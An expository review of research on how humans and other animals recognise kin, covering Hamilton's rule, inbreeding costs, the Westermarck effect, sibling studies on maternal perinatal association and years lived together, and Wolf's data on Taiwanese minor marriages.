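# How humans recognise their relatives: living together, a mother's care of a newborn, facial resemblance and other cues

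## Why relatives have to be recognised by cues

Kin recognition is the ability of an animal to tell its genetic relatives from other members of its species. Many animals have it, including humans, who rarely want sex with close relatives and usually help them more than strangers. People can't perceive genes, so someone who treats another person as a brother is responding to signs that usually go with being a brother, such as having grown up in the same house or been fed by the same mother. Biologists call these signs kinship cues. Research on human cues has used marriage registers from Taiwan, the marriages of people who grew up in Israeli communes, and games in which players decide whether to trust a face that a computer has blended with their own. This research builds on evolutionary theory from the 1960s.

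### Relatedness and help

Relatedness, written r, is the probability that two people share a given gene through recent common descent. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one of them to each child, so r between parent and child is 0.5. It is also 0.5 between full siblings, because whichever parent gave a woman her copy had an even chance of giving her brother the same one. *Human kin detection*, by Bressan and Kramer, gives r as 0.25 for half siblings, grandparents, aunts and uncles, 0.125 for first cousins, and 1/128 for third cousins, who are hardly closer than two people picked at random. The definition specifies recent common descent because any two humans share nearly all their DNA, and that general likeness doesn't affect whether a gene for helping relatives can spread.

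In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton used r to explain how a gene could spread even if it made its carrier have fewer offspring so that someone else could have more. If the helper has c fewer offspring, the recipient has b more, and the recipient carries the same gene with probability r, then on average the gene loses c copies through the helper and gains rb through the recipient. It can spread when rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. In principle, a gene could spread even by leading its carrier to die for relatives, as long as the death saved more than two siblings or more than eight first cousins.

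Hamilton's rule only works if the helper behaves roughly as though it knew r, its relatedness to the animal it helps. Holmes (2004) recounts in *The early history of Hamiltonian-based research on kin recognition* that Hamilton saw this. Hamilton wrote that an animal able to pick out its close relatives among its neighbours would gain by helping only them. He added that it might not need this ability, because an animal that was simply more generous near home would get a similar advantage if its relatives tended to live there.

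### Inbreeding

Avoiding inbreeding is a separate reason to tell kin from non-kin. Most people carry some faulty gene copies that do little harm as long as the other copy works. Relatives are more likely to carry the same faulty copies, so their child is more likely to inherit one from each parent. At any given gene, the chance that a child gets two copies of the same ancestral gene is half the r between its parents, which is one in four if they are full siblings and one in sixteen if they are first cousins. Inbreeding depression is the resulting reduction in survival and health among children of close relatives.

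Children of first cousins are modestly more likely to die early. *Consanguinity and reproductive health among Arabs* cites an estimate, based on over 600,000 pregnancies and live births, of 4.4% more deaths before reproductive age than among children of unrelated parents. *Do consanguineous parents of a child affected by an autosomal recessive disease* gives 3.5%, but cautions that mothers' illiteracy, their age and short gaps between births could account for some of the difference.

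*Associations of autozygosity with a broad range of human phenotypes* (Clark, Okada and colleagues, 2019) estimated how inbred more than 1.4 million people were from long stretches of their DNA where both copies match. People as inbred as a typical child of first cousins had 55% lower odds of having children. Poverty or schooling can't easily explain the effects, because they also held up in comparisons between full siblings, who share a family background but differ by chance in how inbred they are.

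Matings between closer relatives are rare and harder to study. Yengo, Wray and Visscher (2019), in *Extreme inbreeding in a European ancestry sample from the contemporary UK population*, searched the DNA of about 456,000 volunteers in a British health database. They found 125 people, about one in 3,650, whose parents were probably first- or second-degree relatives, such as a parent and child or half siblings. On seven traits, including height and cognitive ability, these people averaged 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations below the population average. The true harm is probably larger, since the most severely affected people are unlikely to volunteer and those who died young could not be included.

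Harm of this kind makes it beneficial to avoid mating with relatives, but it doesn't guarantee that a species will evolve to do so. Pike, Cornwallis and Griffin (2021), in *Why don't all animals avoid inbreeding?*, compared 41 species and found mechanisms for avoiding inbreeding only where inbreeding did harm. Species that mated at random with respect to kinship either seldom met their relatives or suffered little harm from mating with them. One exception is the flour beetles in *Testing for pre- and post-copulatory inbreeding avoidance in the flour beetle*, which did nothing to avoid inbreeding even though their inbred offspring were far less likely to reach adulthood.

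### What makes a cue good

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, argue that humans can't have relied mainly on other people to tell them who their relatives are. Kin terms blur genetic lines, since an "aunt" may be a mother's sister or an uncle's wife. Informants also have interests of their own. For example, a mother with two sons by one man and a daughter by another is equally related to all three (0.5), but each son is related to his brother by 0.5 and to his half-sister by only 0.25. Her genes therefore benefit if each son treats his brother and half-sister alike, but his do not. I think words alone would have been a poor guide, though people may still use them alongside other evidence.

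Using an inherited marker, such as a smell, to compare genes leads to a problem that biologists call Crozier's paradox. If animals help others that share their marker, those with a common marker meet matches more often and so get more help. The common marker spreads until every animal has it, and it can no longer distinguish relatives from others. *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* shows mathematically that markers can stay useful under a wider range of conditions than Crozier thought, provided something keeps rare markers in the population. Even a woman who gives birth to a child is only very probably its genetic mother. Bressan and Kramer describe a woman who turned out not to be the genetic mother of two of her three sons, presumably because she had formed from two fused embryos and her eggs came from both.

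So animals have to guess who their relatives are, and a cue is good to the extent that it is present for kin and absent for non-kin. Relying on a cue can lead an animal to treat a non-relative as kin (a false positive) or a relative as non-kin (a false negative). Making one error rarer makes the other more common, unless the cue itself gets better.

Hamilton's rule can be applied to a fallible cue by using expected relatedness. Suppose that when a particular cue is present, there is a 90% chance that the other person is a full sibling and a 10% chance that they are a stranger. Expected relatedness is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45, so the rule favours helping when the benefit is more than about 2.2 times the cost (1 ÷ 0.45). For someone known to be a full sibling, the threshold would be 2, so a 10% chance of error barely changes what the helper should do.

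How often a cue is right depends on how many of the people around are siblings. Suppose 90% of siblings and 10% of non-siblings show the cue. If half the children a girl meets are her siblings, nine in ten of those who show the cue are siblings. If only one in ten is a sibling, just half of those who show it are, so expected r drops to 0.25 and the benefit of helping has to exceed four times the cost. Arguments about human cues therefore depend heavily on the make-up of ancestral groups.

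The same estimate of relatedness also matters when choosing a mate. An expected r of 0.45 means an expected inbreeding level of 0.225 in a child, more than three times that of first cousins' children. But here the two possible errors do different amounts of harm, as Park, Schaller and Van Vugt discuss at length in *The Psychology of Human Kin Recognition*. Someone who mistakes a stranger for a sibling loses one possible partner, which matters little if there are others. Someone who mistakes a sibling for a stranger may have a child with poor prospects, and for a woman that also means a pregnancy and a long period of feeding. One would therefore expect people to turn down a mate on weaker evidence of kinship than they would need before making a large sacrifice for someone. Turning down a mate can be the worse error, however, if the relative is distant and partners are scarce. Debra Lieberman,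 John Tooby and Leda Cosmides have proposed that the human mind holds a single estimate for each familiar person, a "kinship index", and uses it for both decisions.

### Location, association and resemblance

Biologists commonly sort the cues that animals use to recognise kin into location, association and phenotype matching, which means judging kinship by looks or smell. Belding's ground squirrel, a burrowing rodent of mountain meadows in the American West, uses all three. Females settle near their birthplace among mothers, sisters and daughters, while males move away. The females give alarm calls that warn relatives at some risk to themselves. Having close female relatives nearby seems to help adult females survive. Mateo, Brooks and Dosmann (2026), in *Kin count*, found that 52% of adult females with close female relatives alive survived to the next summer (147 of 283), against 40% of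 those without (145 of 360). But each additional adult female relative cut a juvenile female's odds of surviving her first year by about 15%, probably through competition for food or shelter.

A squirrel mother at first recognises her pups by location. They spend about 25 days underground in a burrow that she uses alone, so any pup in it is almost certainly hers. When the biologist Paul Sherman left other females' pups at burrow entrances, mothers carried them in and raised them. According to Mateo (2004), in *Recognition systems and biological organization*, they did this only until their own young were about 25 days old, when litters come above ground and start to mix. After that, they rejected other females' pups. Holmes later put unfamiliar 15-day-old pups into mothers' nest boxes. The mothers investigated these pups for longer than their own, which showed that they could tell them apart,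 but still reared them. Equal treatment is therefore weak evidence that an animal can't recognise its kin.

Cuckoos exploit location cues. Many nesting birds treat any egg in their nest as their own, so a cuckoo that lays there gets its chick raised by the hosts. A bird that follows this rule would still do well on average, as long as most eggs in its nest are its own.

Association means treating the individuals one grew up with as kin. Researchers separate its effects from those of genetic relatedness by cross-fostering, which means swapping newborns between litters so that some animals grow up with unrelated nestmates and apart from their siblings. Holmes and Sherman did this with Belding's and Arctic ground squirrels in *The Ontogeny of Kin Recognition in Two Species of Ground Squirrels* (1982), and later put pairs together in an arena. Animals from the same nest were equally aggressive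 to each other whether siblings or foster nestmates. Association also affects mating. In *Kin recognition for incest avoidance in Damaraland mole-rats, Fukomys damarensis*, opposite-sex relatives who had not grown up together bred about as often as unrelated strangers, while none of the females paired with a familiar male had a litter.

More surprisingly, among squirrels that grew up in different nests, sisters were less aggressive to each other than unrelated females were. Relatedness made no difference in pairs that included a male. Holmes and Sherman suggested that the squirrels used phenotype matching, in which an animal learns the smell of its nestmates, or its own, and compares strangers with it. But the separated sisters had still shared a womb. *The prenatal foundations of kin recognition* (2025), a review, argues that chemicals, sounds and touch can make embryos familiar with their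 kin before birth and shape their preferences afterwards. Holmes later found that females were also less hostile to unfamiliar paternal half-sisters than to unrelated females. Paternal half-sisters have different mothers and so never share a womb, which suggests that prenatal familiarity can't fully explain the squirrels' behaviour.

Matching also develops later than familiarity. Mateo (2017), in *The ontogeny of kin-recognition mechanisms in Belding's ground squirrels*, swapped pups within two days of birth and tested their responses to odours. At 15 days the pups could tell their foster mother's smell from a stranger's, but they showed no sign of distinguishing their genetic mother's smell from that of another unfamiliar female until 30 days, around the age when pups begin to meet relatives from outside the burrow.

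An animal that learns its template from companions who are not its relatives may mistake other animals for kin. Holmes describes an experiment on sweat bees, whose guards decide which bees may enter the nest. Some guards had grown up as the only member of their family among five bees from another. These guards had learned the smell of family from their nestmates, and they admitted 73% of their nestmates' sisters, whom they had never met, but 29% of their own sisters.

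### Westermarck and Freud

Edward Westermarck, a Finnish social scientist, proposed in 1891 that humans avoid incest through something like the association cue. He argued that people who are in close contact as children feel a sexual aversion to each other as adults, whether or not they are related. The aversion usually arises between siblings only because siblings usually grow up together. He thought the incest taboo grew out of this aversion.

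In *Totem and Taboo* (1913), Sigmund Freud argued that a child's earliest sexual wishes are directed at its own family, and that the incest taboo exists to suppress them. He borrowed the anthropologist James Frazer's argument that there is no need for a law against something nobody wants to do. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since laws also forbid many things that only a few people want to do. If Freud was right, growing up together should not by itself extinguish desire, and the desire should show where no taboo applies.

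Brothers and sisters in ordinary families usually share genes and a childhood, and they learn early that sex between them is forbidden. Any of these could explain why they avoid it. To separate these explanations, researchers need to study people for whom the factors don't all occur together, such as unrelated children who were raised like siblings and whose elders want them to marry, or siblings who grew up in separate homes.

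## Siblings: a mother's care of a newborn and years lived together

In ordinary families, only the older of two siblings can be at home when the other is born. Some half-siblings and step-siblings live together throughout childhood, and others for only a year or two. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, used these differences to ask which cues lead people to treat someone as a sibling, and whether the same cues affect both helping and sexual aversion. Earlier tests of Westermarck's idea had mostly counted marriages, births and divorces, which measure sexual feelings only indirectly and don't measure help.

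### The model

In the model, some parts of the brain only register cues to kinship. One registers maternal perinatal association (MPA), seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Another tracks coresidence duration, the number of years one has lived with the other person while growing up. Lieberman and colleagues allowed that others might register facial resemblance or smell. All of them feed a kinship estimator, a set of rules that turns the cues into the kinship index, the mind's estimate of r.

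Two separate sets of mental programs then use the index. One makes a person more willing to help someone for whom their index is high, and the other makes the thought of sex with them repellent. None of this has to be conscious, so a woman's index for her step-brother could be high even though she knows they aren't related.

Lieberman and colleagues argue that people can't learn from experience which cues to use. To learn that sharing a house is a better sign of kinship than sharing a hair colour, a child would have to check both signs against people's true relatedness, which she doesn't know. A child who eats a bad berry feels ill and can learn from it, but she gets no such feedback when she shares food with a neighbour's son in the belief that he is her brother. They conclude that natural selection must have specified the core cues in advance, and that it could only have favoured cues that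 reliably went with kinship in ancestral groups.

This argument still allows for some learning. Once a built-in cue has picked out a few relatives, a child could learn further cues from them, such as what her family looks like. Other people could also tell her who her brothers are. The conclusion that the core cues are innate therefore depends on the further claim that such testimony was too unreliable to learn from.

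Lieberman and colleagues chose MPA and coresidence by considering how hunter-gatherers live. A mother nurses her newborn and keeps it close, so a baby that one's own mother is nursing is very probably her child, and therefore at least one's half-sibling. A younger child can't use this cue to recognise an older sibling, but can use coresidence instead. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection*, a summary by the same research group, explains that hunter-gatherer bands often split up and later rejoin, and that children stay with their parents, especially their mothers, during these splits. Over the years, a child therefore spends more time with siblings than with the band's other children. Since parental care tapers off only in late adolescence, Lieberman and colleagues expected years of coresidence to count until about age 18, whereas some earlier researchers had proposed that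 only a short period in early childhood matters.

If MPA is the better cue, the estimator should rely on it whenever it is available. Years together should then matter for people without MPA, but matter little or not at all for people with it.

### The 2007 results

Lieberman and colleagues asked more than 600 people, most of them students, about their siblings. They counted the years each participant had lived with a sibling before turning 18. They recorded maternal perinatal association (MPA) as present if the participant had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain that the two of them had the same biological mother, and as absent otherwise.

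To measure help, they asked 154 participants how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney, on a scale from 0 to 6. To measure sexual aversion, they asked participants to rate how disgusting they would find kissing or having sex with an opposite-sex sibling. Some also ranked a sexual act with the sibling against other unpleasant acts. Women's ratings were almost all at the top of the scale, so the analysis of ratings covers only men. As an indirect measure, participants ranked 19 acts, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how morally wrong they found them.

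The table gives the correlation between years lived together and each measure. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Here r always means relatedness, although researchers usually write correlations as r too.

| Measure | Without MPA | With MPA |
|---|---|---|
| Help (favours and kidney) | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
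| Moral ranking of sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

Without MPA, people who had lived longer with a sibling helped that sibling more and were more disgusted by the thought of sex with them. With MPA, years together made no detectable difference, and help was high however long they had lived together. Help averaged 8.5 out of 16 with MPA and 7.0 without it. MPA significantly changed the effect of years together on every measure except the moral ranking, which had the fewest participants (74). A correlation of 0.41 is respectable for a survey, but it leaves more than four-fifths of the variation in help unexplained.

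Years spent with a sibling didn't predict how generous participants considered themselves in general, with correlations of 0.00 and 0.01 on two questions. This is evidence against the explanation that stable families simply raise generous people.

Lieberman and colleagues also compared the two cues among people with younger siblings, since only they could have both. In 128 such pairs, MPA still predicted help after they controlled for years together (a correlation of 0.22), but years together no longer predicted help after they controlled for MPA (0.04). However, only about two dozen of these pairs lacked MPA, and in nearly all of those the younger child was a step-sibling or a paternal half-sibling.

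Among people without MPA, help and disgust rose gradually with years together, and the fitted lines reached the level of people with MPA somewhere between 14 and 18 years. This makes sense if each year together is weak evidence of kinship and a mother nursing a newborn is strong evidence from the start. A cousin or a neighbour's child might be around for a year or two, but few children other than siblings stay for 15. The range of 14 to 18 years is rough because it comes from the point where the fitted lines cross. Since the count of years together stopped at 18, younger siblings reached the same level only after spending most of their childhood with the older one.

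Total years also predicted most of the measures better than the age at which the siblings began living together. This is evidence against a short sensitive period in early childhood, but it is not conclusive, because people who began living with a sibling early usually also lived with them longer. Among participants without MPA, the correlation between their own starting age and total years was between −0.79 and −0.92. Lieberman and colleagues accept that separating the two effects will require a sample in which starting age and total years are less strongly correlated.

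### Does the pattern show a single index?

Lieberman and colleagues argue that if MPA and years together each acted directly on help and on disgust, their effects should add up, and a person with MPA should still become more helpful with each extra year. Since the table shows that extra years had no effect on these people's helpfulness, they conclude that some mechanism must combine the cues before they affect behaviour, using a rule such as "if MPA is present, set the index high, otherwise count the years". They also argue that help and disgust must depend on the same index because both followed the same pattern.

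The evidence that people have a rule for combining the cues is stronger than the evidence that a single index guides both help and mating. Two separate estimators, one for help and one for mating, would use the same cues to solve the same problem, so natural selection might well have given them the same rule. The best way to distinguish a single index from two estimators would be to test whether people who are unusually helpful to a particular sibling are also unusually averse to sex with that sibling, beyond what the cues predict. The 2007 study couldn't test this because different participants apparently answered the questions about help and disgust.

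The interaction could also arise without a combining rule. A participant with MPA has, by definition, lived with the sibling since the sibling was born. If both stay at home, the years they live together before the participant turns 18 equal 18 minus the age gap. A low number of years together therefore usually means a much younger brother or sister, who is likely to need more help. For a participant with an older sibling, a low number often means a half-sibling or step-sibling who lived mostly elsewhere. Years together would then predict help among people with older siblings because they track how closely related the siblings are. Among people with younger siblings, the youngest siblings' greater need for help could hide any effect of years together.

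There is some evidence that family make-up and need play a part. Sznycer and colleagues found in 2016 that people helped a younger sibling more when the age gap was bigger. But when they controlled for age gap and reported relatedness in two pooled data sets of about 500 sibling pairs each, seeing one's mother care for the newborn (MPA) still changed the effect of years lived together, so family make-up and need can't be the whole explanation.

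### Replications

The 2016 study mainly tested whether the findings on help would hold up elsewhere. It used five student samples, two from California and one each from Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and a sixth sample from a remote coastal village of about 600 people on the Caribbean island of Dominica. Most families in the village grow much of their own food, mothers commonly breastfeed, and about a fifth of families include children by different fathers. Interviewers there asked 86 villagers whether they would give a sibling half of their payment for taking part, care for the sibling in sickness, or serve some of the sibling's jail sentence.

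In five samples, years lived together predicted help among people without MPA, with correlations from 0.35 in Dominica to 0.63 in Hawaii. Among people with MPA the correlations were between −0.28 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant. The result in Argentina was weaker, with correlations of 0.19 without MPA and −0.06 with it, and neither the 0.19 nor the difference was quite significant. Each participant there answered a single question about one sibling, how far that sibling could count on them. The average answer was 8.6 out of 9, which left little variation for any cue to explain. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that people may also draw sharper distinctions when they rate several siblings at once, in which case the larger correlations elsewhere could partly reflect the design of the questionnaire.

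The first Californian sample in the 2016 paper is probably the same as the 2007 sample. In both, participants were aged 16 to 21 (mean 18.44, standard deviation 0.82) and answered the same two questions, about favours and donating a kidney. They described 294 sibling pairs in one paper and 287 in the other. If the samples are the same, the 2016 paper contains five new tests, of which four clearly succeeded.

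Those tests still matter because the original result on help was less secure than it looked. Its 287 pairs came from only 154 people, and siblings described by the same person aren't independent observations. Lieberman and colleagues repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen sibling per person and reported that the correlations were unchanged. The correlation was still 0.43 without MPA, but it was 0.18 with MPA. The difference between the two falls just short of significance on the test they had used for the full data. Sznycer and colleagues used statistical models that allow for several siblings per person, and found the interaction in every sample except Argentina's.

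The pattern also holds among adults who left home long ago. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2021), in *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, used a large general-population sample of younger and middle-aged Finns. They compared sibling relationships within families, which removes the influence of anything the siblings share, such as their parents' income. With MPA, adult siblings had frequent contact, felt close and helped each other regardless of how long they had lived together. Without MPA, contact, closeness and help all increased with the number of years they had lived together.

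One finding about gender in the Finnish data is doubtful. The published paper reports that years lived together were more strongly linked to help between siblings of opposite gender, but an earlier version, *Relationship quality among younger and middle-aged siblings*, reports a stronger link between siblings of the same gender. In Germany, *Relationship quality among half siblings* (Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2019) found that adults who had lived with their half-siblings as children had more contact with them and felt closer to them than those who had not.

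Fewer studies have replicated the findings on sexual aversion. Lieberman has used the two cues to reinterpret the Taiwanese marriage records, which the next section covers. The most direct new test is *The Westermarck effect revisited* (De Smet, Van Speybroeck and Verplaetse, 2014). Women students in Belgium looked at sexual and neutral photographs and imagined themselves and their brother or partner doing what the photographs showed. As they did so, electrodes on the skin recorded small movements of the facial muscles used in expressions of disgust.

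According to Sznycer and colleagues, the longer a woman had lived with an older brother, the stronger her facial disgust at the thought of sex with him, and the interaction with MPA also appeared. Measuring facial responses avoids the problem that forced the 2007 study to drop women's ratings, because these responses can vary even when everyone ticks "extremely disgusting". They are also less likely to reflect what people think is the proper answer. The same Ghent students supplied the Belgian data on help, so both help and aversion followed the predicted pattern in at least one group.

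### Fathers and half-siblings

Seeing one's mother care for a newborn (maternal perinatal association, or MPA) doesn't distinguish a full sibling from a maternal half-sibling, because she cares for both. Seeing one's father with the newborn could in principle distinguish them, which would be useful because Hamilton's rule favours helping a full sibling in more situations than helping a half-sibling.

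Sznycer and colleagues tested whether living with a shared father affects how much people help their siblings. They recorded whether participants shared a father with each sibling and had lived with both of them just after the sibling's birth. In the five samples with this information, association with the father had no effect on help once the analysis accounted for whether participants had seen their mother caring for the newborn. Among those who had seen this, participants who had also lived with a shared father were no more helpful than those who hadn't.

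They attribute this to fatherhood always having been less certain than motherhood. They cite estimates that between 2% and 9% of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child, which makes a father's presence a weaker sign of kinship. The test could easily have missed a small effect, though, because only 53 younger siblings in the four pooled samples had the mother cue without the father cue. The comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation.

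The lack of a cue from the father does fit how people treated their half-siblings. Participants were as willing to help a younger maternal half-sibling as a younger full sibling, although the half-sibling is half as closely related to them. They were much less willing to help a younger paternal half-sibling, who is just as closely related as a maternal one but was usually born to a woman in another household. With older siblings, willingness to help roughly followed the number of years lived together. In the pooled Californian and Belgian data, participants had lived on average 14.4 years with an older full sibling, 10.2 with a maternal half-sibling, 3.6 with a paternal half-sibling and 2.3 with a step-sibling, and they were most willing to help full siblings and least willing to help step-siblings. They favoured paternal half-siblings over step-siblings even though the difference in years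 together wasn't significant. Some other cue to a shared father may therefore exist, but this preference didn't appear in the other pooled data set.

Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, studied families with a mix of full, half and step-siblings. They collected 330 questionnaires from 196 people about their childhood relationships with particular siblings. Closer relatives had warmer relationships only if they had met monthly or less often. Among siblings who had lived together or met at least weekly, the overall quality of the relationship didn't depend on relatedness. But full siblings quarrelled and competed more than half-siblings, which Gyuris and colleagues attributed to rivalry for the attention of the same two parents.

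Gyuris and colleagues conclude that living together matters more than genes. But the siblings in their sample who had lived together were almost all full siblings or maternal half-siblings, with very few step-siblings or paternal half-siblings. MPA doesn't distinguish full siblings from maternal half-siblings, so it isn't surprising that the results for these two groups were similar. The study can't show that people treat unrelated children they grew up with as they treat full siblings. They also point out that children who see each other often have more chances to return favours, which could make them close without any estimate of kinship.

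### Cues or beliefs

People usually know which of their siblings are full, half or step, but Lieberman and colleagues say that this knowledge made little difference to sexual aversion. Among people with older siblings, years lived together predicted all three measures of aversion even after they controlled for knowledge of relatedness, while that knowledge predicted none of the measures once they controlled for years together.

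For help, the 2007 results were the other way round. With years together held constant, reported relatedness correlated with help at 0.29. With reported relatedness held constant, years together correlated with help at only 0.12, which wasn't significant. These figures are in the paper's supplement. According to the main text, beliefs failed to predict "most measures", which is true but easy to misread.

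Step-siblings and adopted siblings provide a better test, because people know that they aren't related to them. Years together still predicted help towards older step-siblings and adopted siblings (a correlation of 0.38 in 22 pairs) and men's disgust at sex with them (0.47 in 16 pairs). People usually do more for someone they have known longer, which can explain the result on help. Disgust is harder to explain, as there is no obvious reason why friendship alone should make the thought of sex more repellent. The disgust result would be good evidence that cues can override what people know if it held in a larger sample, but with 16 pairs it is only suggestive.

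Beliefs about relatedness played a larger role in the 2016 data. After Sznycer and colleagues controlled for MPA, years together, age gap and country, reported relatedness still predicted help in both pooled data sets. In a rough comparison based on their estimates for people without MPA, being a full sibling rather than an unrelated one predicted about as much extra help as 18 years of living together in the data from California and Belgium, and less than half as much in the data from California and Hawaii.

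Reported relatedness measures more than belief, however. Lieberman and colleagues estimate that 95 to 98% of such reports are genetically correct, so the variable could also pick up the effect of any unmeasured cue that goes with shared genes, such as facial resemblance. It also reflects how parents talk about the children and how relatives treat them. The result still shows that maternal perinatal association (MPA) and years together, as these studies measured them, don't account for everything that makes people help their siblings.

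A more serious problem is how MPA was measured. None of these studies recorded whether a child saw its mother caring for a baby. In most, the researchers inferred it from where people had lived and whether they reported having the same biological mother. In the four pooled 2016 samples, 385 of the younger siblings were full or maternal half-siblings, and the MPA cue was counted as present for all but ten. Participants who knew that a younger sibling had the same mother therefore almost always counted as having MPA. Controlling for reported relatedness doesn't remove this problem, because maternal and paternal half-siblings have the same r.

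Lieberman and colleagues tested whether maternal perinatal association (MPA), which means seeing one's mother care for a newborn sibling, predicted help to younger siblings better than its two parts did. It was a better predictor than either having the same mother or having lived together from the sibling's birth. But one part occurs without the other only in unusual families, so this result must depend on a small number of pairs.

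In a family that adopts a newborn, an older child sees their mother caring for the baby but knows that she didn't give birth to it. If the model is right, the older child should come to treat the baby much like a full sibling. The usual scoring can't test this because it counts the cue as present only when the siblings share a biological mother, so it records the cue as absent in the families where it would be most informative. The 2016 study also listed only two adopted younger siblings.

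MPA is also closely tied to birth order. In Argentina, 106 of the 107 participants with MPA described a younger sibling and the other described a twin, while 92 of the 94 without it described an older sibling. Parents often expect older children to look after younger ones, and an older child might feel responsible for a little brother however long they had lived together. A younger child has no such duty, so how much she helps might depend on how well she knows her older sibling. These differences would produce the same pattern for help, but they wouldn't explain why disgust also followed that pattern, so the evidence on aversion is especially important to the model.

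### Sexual contact between siblings

Nearly all the evidence on aversion concerns how people feel when they imagine sex with a sibling. If the model is right, sexual contact should be more common between siblings who lacked the cues. Bevc and Silverman tested an early version of this idea in *Early proximity and intimacy between siblings and incestuous behavior* (1993) by comparing students who reported sexual contact with a sibling to matched students who didn't. Siblings who had been apart for more than a year before age six were more likely to have had or attempted intercourse, but less likely to have had other sexual contact.

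A much larger survey gives the model mixed support. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, questioned 1,863 adults with at least one opposite-sex sibling, mostly in North America and Germany. About 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, starting at age ten on average. It was more common between half-siblings and step-siblings than between full siblings. People who had grown up in closer proximity to their sibling were less likely to report it, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for many other factors.

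That list included disgust at sibling incest and sexual interest in the sibling. In the model, cues affect behaviour through these feelings, so controlling for them would remove the link with proximity even if the model were correct. A separate analysis supports this reading. Proximity was associated with lower sexual interest in the sibling, which was associated with less contact.

The result for MPA is a bigger problem. MPA was unrelated to sexual contact even before controls, including among older siblings, and it was also unrelated to disgust. Some features of the survey might explain the missing link with contact. The survey counted contact whichever sibling had started it, and about half of the incidents were coercive, so the participant's own aversion often couldn't have prevented them. Participants also described much of the contact before age 12 as a game. But these points don't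 explain the missing link with disgust. Babchishin and colleagues suggest that differences in wording may be responsible, since they know of no validated measure of kinship cues.

The conflict with the 2007 study is smaller than it first appears. In that study, too, people with MPA reported only slightly more aversion than people without it, and the difference was not significant on any of the three measures. The significant finding for disgust was that years lived together predicted it only when MPA was absent. Babchishin and colleagues entered proximity and MPA as separate predictors, which doesn't test that interaction.

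## Marriages between children raised together in Taiwan

Until the mid-twentieth century, many families in northern Taiwan raised an unrelated girl alongside a son and then married the two to each other. These marriages provided a test of Westermarck's view, which Freud rejected, that growing up together is enough to extinguish sexual desire. The American anthropologist Arthur Wolf spent more than forty years studying how the marriages turned out.

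### Minor marriage and the registers

Wolf's *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* describes two ways Chinese parents could find a wife for a son. In a major marriage, the bride was a young adult whom the groom usually first met on the wedding day. In a minor marriage, his parents took in a little girl, often a baby, and raised her to be his wife. Women commonly gave away a newborn daughter and raised a son's future wife in her place. When Wolf began fieldwork in the late 1950s, nearly half the women over thirty in the area had married this way.

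Minor marriage was cheaper because it avoided the brideprice and the feast. Mattison, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls*, add that it spared families the friction between a mother-in-law and a bride who arrived as an adult, since the mother-in-law had reared the girl herself and had often breastfed her. People still looked down on it. Parents arranged these marriages, so the couples had not chosen each other out of attraction, as couples elsewhere often do.

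Wolf could study these marriages in large numbers because Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945 and closely monitored its people. In 1905 the police interviewed every adult on the island and recorded dates of birth and adoption, and the date and form of each marriage. After that, household heads had ten days to report any birth, death, adoption, marriage or divorce. The police visited every household at least twice a year to check, and severely punished failures to report. Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from these registers.

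### Fertility, divorce and affairs

Wolf reports that women who had joined their future husband's family at an early age had 40% lower fertility than women in major marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. According to relatives and neighbours interviewed about 551 women, those who had married a childhood companion were also more than twice as likely to have had affairs as those who had married a stranger. Gossip is unreliable evidence of affairs, and neighbours may have been readier to believe it of women in a despised form of marriage.

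The registers do not directly record desire, so Wolf used births as a sign of it. The marital fertility rate is the number of births to married women aged 15 to 45, divided by the number of years they spent married at those ages. A rate of 185 per 1,000 years of marriage means about one birth every five and a half years.

Divorce was rare because people regarded it as almost polluting, but the few couples who risked it may have been those with the strongest aversion. Wolf's fertility/divorce index therefore subtracts five births for every divorce. If a group of women had 200 births and 10 divorces in 1,000 years of marriage, their fertility rate would be 200 and their index 150.

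The table covers minor marriages of women born between 1890 and 1920 in 65 villages and two small towns. It leaves out marriages in which the wife arrived before her husband was born or the husband was at least eight years older. The last column isn't in Wolf's paper, but the number of divorces can be calculated by subtracting the index from the fertility rate and dividing by five.

| Wife's age on joining the family | Years of marriage | Births per 1,000 years | Fertility/divorce index | Divorces per 1,000 years |
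|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23,284 | 185 | 122 | 13 |
| 1 | 4,966 | 197 | 134 | 13 |
| 2 | 3,524 | 210 | 159 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,590 | 229 | 167 | 12 |
| 4 | 1,852 | 238 | 176 | 12 |
| 5 | 2,471 | 225 | 184 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,851 | 235 | 194 | 8 |
| 7 | 1,441 | 253 | 218 | 7 |
| 8 | 1,764 | 242 | 222 | 4 |
| 9 | 1,729 | 266 | 248 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,671 | 265 | 220 | 9 |

Wives who joined the family at ten had 43% more births per year of marriage than those who joined before their first birthday. For wives who joined between 11 and 14, the rate ranged from 250 to 290. The figures for later arrivals are less reliable because families preferred to adopt early, and girls adopted before their first birthday account for 44% of all the years of marriage.

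Wolf's paper contains some minor errors, none of which affects the trend. The index table gives 3,284 years of marriage for age 0, with the first digit missing. The text puts the dip in the index at age eleven, but it is at ten. It also describes the range of the index as nearly twice that of the fertility rate, although going by the figures it is about 1.4 times as wide.

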